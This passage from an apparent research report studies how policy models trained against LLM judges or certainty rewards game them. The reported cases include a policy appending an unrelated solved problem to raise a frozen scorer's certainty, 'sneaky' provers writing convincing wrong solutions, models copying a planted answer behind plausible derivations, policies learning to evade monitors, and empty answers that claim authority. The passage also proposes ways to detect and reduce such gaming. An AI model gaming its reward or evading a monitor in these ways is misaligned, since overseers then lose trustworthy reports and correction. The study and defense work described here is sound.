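Gan and colleagues responded by capping the length of non-thinking responses separately for each question. The cap was twice the average length of the solutions the model wrote after thinking about that question. A non-thinking response above the cap got −2 points even if correct. Non-thinking responses then averaged 995 tokens on the same AIME problems, although the model chose that mode for only 1.7% of its responses there. Words that indicate reasoning appeared in fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses on every dataset. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while its average response shrank from 12,736 tokens to 5,893.

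AdaptThink, another earlier system, used one length cap for all questions, and its non-thinking responses on these problems still averaged 4,076 to 6,549 tokens. A uniform cap is a poor way to detect reasoning in non-thinking responses because a plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than the full reasoning on an easy one.

If training updates the judge as well as the policy, and rewards the judge for brevity, the judge could learn to move its deliberation out of the reasoning field and into the text around its verdict, where a token counter might miss it. A frozen judge isn't trained, so this incentive doesn't apply to it.

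### Certainty as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which trains a policy with GRPO on nothing but its own certainty. At each position, the method computes

C = −(1 / |V|) · Σ log(|V| · pⱼ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and pⱼ the probability of token j. The reward, called self-certainty, is the average of C over the output. C is zero when all tokens are equally likely and has no upper limit. In a vocabulary of four tokens, raising the top token's probability from 0.97 to 0.9997, with the rest shared equally, lowers the entropy only from 0.17 to 0.003, but raises C from 2.1 to 5.5. Self-certainty therefore keeps rewarding a policy for ruling out alternatives long after its entropy is close to zero.

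The early results were good. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, trained on competition mathematics:

| Benchmark | Before training | Intuitor, step 10 | Intuitor, final | GRPO with gold answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH | 54.4% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 63.6% |

Intuitor nearly matched GRPO trained on gold answers, and it did better on code, which was not in the training data. Its score on the LiveCodeBench programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO's fell to 8.5%. But Intuitor's whole gain on mathematics came in the first ten training steps.

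Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on self-certainty and on two rewards based on entropy and log-probability. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. They counted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the MATH-500 problems, separating those in the required format from the rest:

| Step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
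|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261. The early gain came from formatting. The model never solved more problems than at the start, and by step 40 it solved fewer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that all three rewards lower entropy in a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every token. With self-certainty, a training step changes each token's score in proportion to p − 1/|V|, where p is the token's probability and |V| is the vocabulary size. Tokens that are already more likely than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely, whether or not the answer is correct.

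Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical text, kept improving instead of declining. Instruction-tuned models gained little from the start, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their lower initial entropy. They tested this idea by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures closer to the base model started with higher entropy and improved much more.

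### From early gains to collapse

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found a much more severe decline when training Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's reward. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also ended at zero.

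One of their examples shows how certainty can rise without better reasoning. In a problem involving the divisors of 284, the policy computed that 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors but left out 142 every time. Its response had an average self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the response from its best checkpoint. Repeating a check makes the next repetition easier to predict, even if every repetition misses the same mistake.

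Lu and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting version of the reward. Their method sorts the certainties of a response's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows along that ranking. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, so a few extremely certain passages are no longer enough to win. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. The method also leaves out short responses and groups in which all rewards are equal.

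At step 40, this policy still had an accuracy of 76.40%. A simpler variant, which rewarded the two responses with the highest average certainty, peaked at 75.89% but had fallen to 65.54% by then and ended at 6.14%. Over 12 benchmarks, the new method's final checkpoint averaged 45.29%, against 43.46% for Intuitor's best checkpoint, which the researchers had to pick using gold labels. These results show a slower decline in the tested runs, but they don't guarantee that accuracy won't decline, because the reward still ignores correctness.

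The effect on calibration depends on when in training it is measured. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor's policy was more certain overall than one trained on gold answers, and that its certainty also best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. They infer it partly from the declining frequency of words such as "but" and "wait" in Qwen3-1.7B's responses, which fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps, and not from a direct measure of calibration error. For a while, a policy's certainty can become better at ranking its answers even as its calibration worsens. Once accuracy reaches zero, as in the runs by Lu and colleagues, there are no right answers to rank, and any remaining confidence is misplaced.

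### Text that makes a fixed model certain

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model read the policy's answers, and used the frozen copy's self-certainty, rather than the policy's, as the reward. This is the closest published parallel to an effort signal, because the policy could raise its reward only by changing the text that another model read.

Around step 100, the policy learned to answer the question and then append an unrelated, already solved problem. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The extra problem evidently contained text that the frozen model could easily predict, which raised the average.

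The same setup remained stable when the certainty score came from the policy's current weights. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the reward along with the policy prevents this exploit. But the collapse that Lu and colleagues observed also happened with current weights, so updating the scorer does not make certainty a safe reward in general. A frozen judge avoids the drift that comes from shared weights but gives the policy a fixed target to exploit.

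### Certainty rewards for correct answers only

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, combined an entropy reward with gold answers. A wrong answer gets −1 and a correct one gets 1 + λE, where E measures how entropy falls over the reasoning and λ sets its weight. If Hₜ is the entropy at step t, then

Sₜ = 0.9 · Sₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ)

and E is the sum of all Sₜ, starting from S₁ = 0. Early drops count for more because they carry over into later steps. Suppose entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.2 over a four-step trace. If the drop comes at the second step, E is 2.17, and if it comes at the last step, E is 0.8. The policy can therefore explore at first, but it earns more by settling on an approach early.

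On four benchmarks, this training raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model from 58.1% to 68.0% and cut its average response length from about 8,500 tokens to 2,800. Xiong and colleagues also report gains of 7.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B, with responses 43–49% shorter.

Removing the reward for correctness reversed the gains on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Before training | Entropy and correctness | Entropy alone |
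|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 90.6% | 78.6% |

The two competitions have only 40 and 30 problems, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but all three are in the same direction. With entropy alone, the traces on MATH-500 shrank to about 700 tokens.

The formula can reward a policy for adding unproductive steps, though the policy apparently did not exploit this. If entropy drops early and then stays flat, S remains positive, so every further step adds to the reward. Extending the first example above from four steps to ten, without any new progress, raises E from 2.17 to 4.90. Traces still became shorter in practice, so we can't predict which behavior a policy will learn first just from an incentive in the formula.

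### Entropy loss without an entropy reward

Reinforcement learning can make a model more certain even when certainty is not part of the reward. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with GRPO on scores from a reward model. The entropy of the first token of the model's responses fell steadily with each pass through the data, and its responses to the same prompt became more alike. This entropy was 1.52 after one pass on high-reward examples only, compared with 2.44 after one pass on low-reward examples.

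Tomihari attributes part of the effect to how models represent text. A model turns each context into a list of numbers, or vector, and these vectors tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. An update that makes a token more likely in one context therefore tends to do the same in others. He proves that, if no two vectors point in opposing directions, this part of a rewarded update favors the sampled token most in every context. Since a model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, rewarding them sharpens its existing preferences.

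The experiments cover one fairly small model and only the first token, but they support the concern that a judge that shares weights with the policy, as in COSE, could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Provers and verifiers

The most favorable evidence comes from training that directly rewards ease of checking. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a strong model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. Their remedy builds on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021.

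The game trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong ones that it accepts. Training alternates between the verifier and the provers, so the verifier keeps learning from the latest deceptive solutions, which are labeled as wrong.

As training progressed, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had taken no part in the training, working under a time limit, also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell.

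The two provers faced the same verifier and were both rewarded for its approval, so what separated them was the gold label. For the helpful prover, being convincing paid off only if the answer was correct. The four-output example from the mathematical account shows how much this condition matters. If wrong answers get zero instead of the discounted score cs, the advantages become:

| Output | Discount alone | Discount, with zero for wrong answers |
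|---|---|---|
| Correct and intricate | −0.59 | +0.21 |
| Correct and plain | +0.77 | +1.55 |
| Wrong and fluent | +1.14 | −0.88 |
| Wrong and intricate | −1.33 | −0.88 |

The discount now does what its designer intended, which is to favor the plainer of two correct answers.

The sneaky prover searches for wrong solutions that look right, and retraining on the labels teaches the verifier to reject them before the helpful prover comes to rely on the same tricks. The verifier's small size also helps, because a weak checker trained to reject deceptive solutions accepts a solution only if it is clear. A frozen judge of the same size would not offer this protection. In Wang's experiments, which also used grade-school mathematics, small frozen judges ended up accepting almost everything.

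### From a policy's own trace to a judge's

A policy rewarded for reducing a judge's effort would probably not collapse this quickly. It can end its own reasoning with a single token, but to shorten the judge's reasoning it has to find text that has that effect. Some attempts might even lengthen the judge's reasoning. Adding an irrelevant solved problem to the end of an answer raised a frozen model's average certainty, but a judge that reasons in writing might reason for longer to work out why the problem is there.

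Some of the remedies should carry over better, because they change the reward and not the behavior behind it. A designer could leave the score unchanged when the judge uses up to 1,000 tokens, and multiply it by exp(−(L − 1000)/1000) when the judge uses a larger number, L. In the four-output example, the correct plain answer would then have the largest advantage (+0.83), and the correct intricate answer's advantage would rise from −0.59 to +0.21. The fluent error would still get +0.64 because the judge overrates it, but the policy would gain nothing by cutting the judge's reasoning from 400 tokens to 200.

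In another branch of the project that Raj and colleagues describe, GRPO never divides by a standard deviation below 0.05, which limits how far it can magnify small differences in reward. In the earlier example of four accepted answers with rewards between 0.90 and 0.96, this reduces the largest advantage from 1.34 to 0.6. Small differences in a judge's effort would then have less influence when the judge accepts every answer in a group.

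Withholding the bonus from wrong answers had the largest effect in these experiments, but it is also the hardest condition to transfer. Xiong et al. and Kirchner et al. could do it because they had gold labels during training. Designers use a judge's effort mainly for tasks without such labels, where only the judge's verdict can decide which answers qualify. A wrong answer that the judge accepted would then receive the bonus too.

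## How gaming of the effort signal could be detected

Suppose the judge reaches its verdicts faster and faster as training goes on. That alone says very little about the policy. In this example, the judge spends more tokens on wrong answers than on correct ones, and two very different changes lower its average by the same amount:

| | Share of answers correct | Tokens per correct answer | Tokens per wrong answer | Average |
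|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 400 | 900 | 650 |
| The policy has improved | 80% | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| The policy has learned to cut checking short | 50% | 400 | 600 | 500 |

Steady average effort doesn't show that evaluators are still judging accurately. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved many more wrong programs after the model was trained, although they spent about as long on each. Even when effort falls and accuracy suffers, the effort signal may not be the cause, because training on the verdict alone can also shorten deliberation.

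Five tests can help separate these cases. Nobody seems to have published any of them for a policy trained on a judge's effort, but researchers have run similar tests on other signals, and their results show what can go wrong.

### The signal's AUROC at successive checkpoints

The developer saves copies of the policy at regular intervals and has each copy answer the same held-out questions. The questions must stay the same because the signal loses accuracy when applied to another domain. The frozen judge grades the answers, and the developer uses gold labels to compute an AUROC for how well short judge traces identify correct approvals. Gaming would push this AUROC toward 0.5 or below.

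Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, made this kind of comparison for a model's confidence in its own answers. They fitted confidence estimators to a base model and applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning had taught it to work in several steps with tools. These are the AUROCs on one question-answering benchmark:

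| Estimator | What it uses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE-LR | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| MICE-RF | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| CCPS | Effect of small changes to internal activations | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| HTC | Structure of the model's steps | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the pre-trained model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
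| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

Ren and colleagues describe no reward for appearing confident, so these falls in AUROC look like side effects of training. The model's reasoning was part of the cause. For the first three estimators, the loss persisted on questions where both versions of the model had the same tool results and gave the same answer, and substituting the base model's reasoning recovered 11% to 52% of that loss. A falling AUROC is therefore a good reason to stop trusting a signal, but it does not prove that the policy gamed it.

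Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also mislead. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) includes a baseline that predicts failure only from how far an agent has got into a task. The baseline's AUROC within tasks was 0.651 before training, then 0.677, 0.745 and 0.673 at three later checkpoints. The first and last values differ by only 0.022, so comparing them alone would miss the rise to 0.745.

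Small samples weaken the test further. With 200 correct and 50 wrong approvals, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a change between two checkpoints has to exceed about 0.1 to stand out from noise. A trick that affects only a few outputs won't move the AUROC that much. The test also depends on gold labels that the policy hasn't corrupted, and some policies have produced outputs that deceived other judges too.

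### Effort on wrong outputs

Plotting the judge's effort separately for wrong and correct outputs distinguishes the cases in the last two rows of the opening table. The policy may be gaming the signal if the judge begins to use fewer tokens on wrong outputs and approve more of them, while its token use on correct outputs changes little.

Wang's experiments with grade-school mathematics are a model for this kind of tracking, although they tracked acceptance rather than effort. Before training, Wang set a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed. He then measured the share of wrong answers above it in five-step windows, and counted exploitation as having started only when that share crossed a preset level in two consecutive windows, which guards against mistaking one noisy window for a trend.

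The gold labels also need checking. One sample of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and an automatic parser had marked wrong came from runs where the policy's answer format had drifted. Of these, 17 were correct, and the parser had misread them. In an effort test, misread answers like these would look like errors that the judge approved quickly.

Improvement in the policy can also hide gaming. As the policy gets better, the questions it still gets wrong become harder, which should lengthen the judge's reasoning on wrong outputs. If the policy is also learning to shorten that reasoning, the two effects may cancel out. Comparing only questions that both checkpoints answered wrongly removes most of this problem.

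A token count may also overstate how much checking was done. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in policies in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, where they trained models on mathematics problems that contained the correct answer disguised as an ID number. The models learned to copy the answer while writing plausible derivations, and their reasoning length changed in much the same way as that of a model trained without the planted answers.

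The researchers therefore cut each trace at several points, made the model answer immediately, and measured the average reward at each cut. The area under the resulting reward curve is large when the model could have earned its reward early. This area rose sharply once the copying began and stayed low in the other model.

A developer could apply the same method to a judge by cutting its reasoning at different points and measuring the probability that it would approve a wrong answer. If that probability is 0.9 at every cut, the area under the curve is 0.9, and the rest of the trace made no difference. If it rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as more of the trace is kept, the area is 0.45. The method needs a written trace, so it doesn't work on a judge that outputs only a verdict.

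### Regrading quick approvals

A developer can test whether quick approvals have become less trustworthy by randomly sampling them from an early checkpoint and a late one. The judge regrades both samples with a longer minimum deliberation, and the developer counts how many approvals in each become rejections.

Suppose each sample contains 400 quick approvals, and reversals rise from 3% (12 outputs) to 9% (36 outputs). The standard error of the difference is

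√(0.03 · 0.97 / 400 + 0.09 · 0.91 / 400) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points. The rise of 6 points is 3.6 standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce. With only 100 outputs in each sample, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the same rise would be inconclusive. Regrading slow approvals in the same way would show whether the problem is specific to quick ones.

A judge may change some verdicts when it grades the same outputs again. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) defines the switch rate as the share of items whose verdict changes when the experimenter varies one design choice. Regrading some outputs at the original length of deliberation gives a baseline for reversals not caused by longer deliberation. Longer deliberation may also make little difference. In the paper's test of ten judges on 600 difficult question-answer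 pairs, low and medium reasoning effort gave similar accuracy and similar leniency (the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances), though these judges could see the reference answers.

A judge that reverses its quick verdict after reasoning isn't necessarily correcting a mistake. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On mathematics, the quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of 13 small judges. On general tasks, reasoning was better for 8 of 13, and it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one commonsense test from 71.4% to 94.6%.

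Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the opposite for mathematics. Reasoning helped their judges most in mathematics and coding. The results probably differ because the *SLMJury* judges had a reference answer to compare with, while the judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* had to decide which of two answers was better without one. Designers mostly want effort signals for tasks without reference answers, which favors longer regrading. But Zhang and colleagues also describe judges that reached a worse verdict because their reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.

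Very long deliberation can make a model's predictions much worse. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) tests how well models predict prosecutors' decisions. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 at its high reasoning setting and 0.45 at the highest. A developer should therefore check some of the reversals against gold labels.

The regrading test has its largest blind spot when the judge stays fooled however long it thinks. Leaving mistaken reversals aside, the reversal rate is the share of quick approvals that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that longer thought catches:

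| Checkpoint | Quick approvals that are wrong | Errors caught by longer thought | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Late | 30% | 10% | 3% |

Wrong approvals have become six times as common, but the audit result hasn't changed. So a rise in reversals is evidence of a problem, but a steady rate doesn't rule one out. Training could well produce this pattern, because an error that is hard to spot however long the evaluator deliberates will often be approved quickly too.

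There is indirect evidence that a second, longer evaluation can repeat the first one's mistake. Althoubi found that reasoning made a model's wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. His models were solving problems, not judging answers, but a judge that reasoned its way to the same misconception twice would confirm its own error.

Regrading with a different judge helps, though perhaps less than expected. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized policies during training whenever a monitor detected cheating. The monitor's accuracy fell by 43% over three runs. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. At least part of each audit therefore needs labels from people or from a program that can check the answer.

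### Rewriting with the content fixed

Another test changes the presentation of an output but not its content. A second model rewrites approved outputs from a late checkpoint, keeping every step, number and conclusion but removing features that became common during training, such as a closing claim to have checked the work. The judge grades both versions. If it deliberates much longer over the rewritten versions of wrong outputs, the removed features had been shortening its deliberation.

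Any edit might make a judge deliberate longer, so the test needs a control with unrelated edits of similar size. Suppose the judge uses 300 tokens on the originals, 350 after unrelated edits and 900 after the targeted ones. Removing the targeted features then accounts for 550 of the 600 extra tokens. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used random edits as a control when measuring how well a model could add or remove a single attribute. One grader scored the targeted rewrites above 9 out of 10 and the random edits between 1.8 and 3.2.

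The developer also has to confirm that a rewrite preserves the content. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewrite that is identical to the original or shares less than 55% of its tokens with it. For code, the minimum is 75%, and rewrites of mathematics and code must keep every number. These checks take little compute, but they don't detect whether the rewriter has corrected a faulty step.

Li and colleagues came closest to running this test when they compared JEV's confidence on plain and elaborate versions of the same answers. The test would probably also have exposed the agent in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, whose score rose because it began each explanation with a fixed preamble that added no information. Removing the preamble should have brought the score back down.

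Presentation and content are hard to separate completely. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect single-attribute rewrites as unattainable and uses a language model to approximate them. The test also can't detect an error that the judge misses however the answer is presented. A faithful rewrite of the wrongly added sum in Wang's experiments would preserve the mistake, and the judge would probably still approve the answer.

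### Control runs

None of these tests shows that the effort term caused the change. To show that, a developer needs to train the policy twice more from the same starting point, once without the effort term and once with the effort values shuffled among the outputs in each group. Shuffling keeps the spread of the rewards similar but breaks the connection between each output and the effort the evaluator spent on it.

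If the judge's effort on wrong outputs falls only in runs with the real term, the policy has responded to that term. If effort falls as much without the real term, rewarding the verdict was enough to cause the drop. Each version needs several runs, since Soubki and colleagues saw identical settings lead to opposite outcomes. This test is the most informative of the five but takes the most compute, and it can't detect gaming of the verdict that occurs in every run.

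*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who wrote the judge experiments) shows how controls can help identify why training fails. Wang gave agents a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. In a simulated household, the agents ended up in situations where their predictions were almost always right, and they completed none of their tasks. Reducing the weight of the prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent this collapse, but removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did.

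The same arithmetic applies to an effort penalty. If the judge gives every output in a group the same score s, the rewards are s − ku and the advantages are

A = −(u − mean u) / (standard deviation of u)

The weight k cancels in those groups, so a control run with a tenth of the penalty trains just as strongly against deliberation there. Only a run with k = 0 is a true control.

The *Dark Room* study also tested the predictions as an additional training target instead of a reward. In one comparison, agents trained on the real targets completed 68.6% of their tasks, while agents trained on shuffled or random targets averaged 78.8%. Without the shuffled and random controls, the gain over ordinary training would have looked like a benefit of learning to predict.

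Training on a shuffled signal can itself change the policy, so the shuffled run serves as a baseline for comparison. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that rewards assigned by coin toss can improve a model's performance if the model can already produce useful behavior from the prompt.

### Predicting the first loophole before training

All five tests detect gaming after it has started. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, tried to predict it. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone symbol or an unsupported claim to be correct, which some judges accept even when they can see the reference answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern (p) and how often the judge accepted it (f). With N answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

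exposure = N · p · f

This is the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start. In one run with N = 256, two patterns compared as follows:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The second pattern fooled the judge more easily, but the policy exploited the first, as predicted from exposure. It began doing so at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153.

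The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern named correctly (of 12 runs) | AUROC for whether a pattern is exploited |
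|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The AUROCs come from the 24 runs with the four main judges. The acceptance rate alone was a good predictor of whether a pattern would be exploited, so exposure helped most in predicting which pattern would be exploited first. A judge's ordinary accuracy had no predictive value, and Wong and colleagues likewise found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how reliable it would remain once training began.

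Lyu and colleagues also used exposure to predict which pattern would be exploited first in ten further runs, recording the predictions beforehand. The predictions were correct in all six runs with only two added patterns and in three of the four runs in which a rule rejected one pattern. In two of those four runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had been exploited first before, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. Blocking a single known pattern may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

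Several checks support the measurements. The policy exploited a judge built to accept any answer without a marked result. It exploited nothing in runs without added patterns or in runs with a judge that almost never accepted them. The program that recognized the patterns matched all 6,123 labeled examples and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. The automatic gold labels agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 answers.

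The results cover one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and patterns known in advance. How readily the judge accepts a pattern also doesn't predict when the policy will exploit it. In six runs, the policy exploited a more readily accepted pattern after a less readily accepted one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The judges initially accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, so an accepted empty answer was unusual in its group and received about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy problems. This fits the expectation that an effort signal does the most harm on questions the policy can't answer.

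The method could be extended to effort signals by multiplying exposure by c, the average confidence implied by the judge's effort, although nobody has tested this. Suppose pattern A makes up 2% of answers, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time after long reasoning (c = 0.3). Pattern B makes up 1% of answers, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time after brief reasoning (c = 0.8). A has the higher ordinary exposure, at 3.1 against 2.3. Multiplying by c gives 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B, so B becomes the more likely loophole.

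### Reducing the incentive

The most direct remedy is to keep the effort signal out of the reward and use it only to choose which outputs people inspect. The drawback is that the reward then counts a doubtful approval as much as a confident one. Training on the judge's verdict can also still lower the judge's effort. If the inspections change the reward, the policy again benefits from producing outputs that look easy to judge.

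In experiments with monitors, Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties on flagged outputs suppressed cheating better but gave policies more reason to evade the monitor. Dropping the flagged outputs from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped policies from learning to disguise their internal activations. The policies still exploited mistakes that the monitor had made from the start, and with language-model judges, dropping the outputs brought no benefit.

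Random audits remove the advantage of looking easy because they check quick approvals as often as slow ones. Suppose an approved answer earns a reward of 1, which is replaced with −4 if an audit finds an error. If the developer audits a fifth of all approvals, a wrong answer that the judge approves earns 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−4) = 0 on average, the same as a rejected one. If the developer audits only a tenth, it still earns 0.5. This method requires a trusted grader for many outputs, and a grader that errs will impose the heavy penalty on good answers.

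Wong and colleagues offer some support for randomness. They simulated monitors by randomly flipping a share of the gold labels. Even at 70% accuracy, these simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a policy to learn.

Setting a minimum deliberation length removes the reward for very quick approvals, since every trace reaches the minimum. If a judge uses 250 tokens on 60% of outputs and 1,500 on the rest, it averages 750. With a minimum of 1,000 tokens, it averages 1,200, which is 60% more computation. The signal can no longer distinguish among outputs that used to take fewer than 1,000 tokens, and some judges become less accurate when they reason for longer. A judge may also reach the minimum by repeating itself.

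Refitting the confidence on gold labels during training keeps it current as the link between effort and correctness changes. If 90% of quick approvals are correct, 200 labeled quick approvals give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Each refit should use fresh labels, because a fit to one set may not hold on other data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a judge tuned to match human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

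Refitting also has to keep pace with the policy. In Wang's experiments, the policy substantially fooled one judge after about 17 training steps, and in Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60. A developer who refitted every 100 steps would have trained on a misleading signal for much of that interval.

Ren and colleagues' method needs no new labels. It stops the trained model just before its final answer, samples five short answers and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. It then refits the old confidence scores to that agreement, and reached an average AUROC of 0.721 on four benchmarks. Agreement still predicted correctness after their training, but their training did not reward the model for making a judge's answers agree. As with E-GRM's five quick verdicts, a judge could repeatedly approve a persuasive error, and refitting to that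 agreement would raise the judge's confidence in the error.
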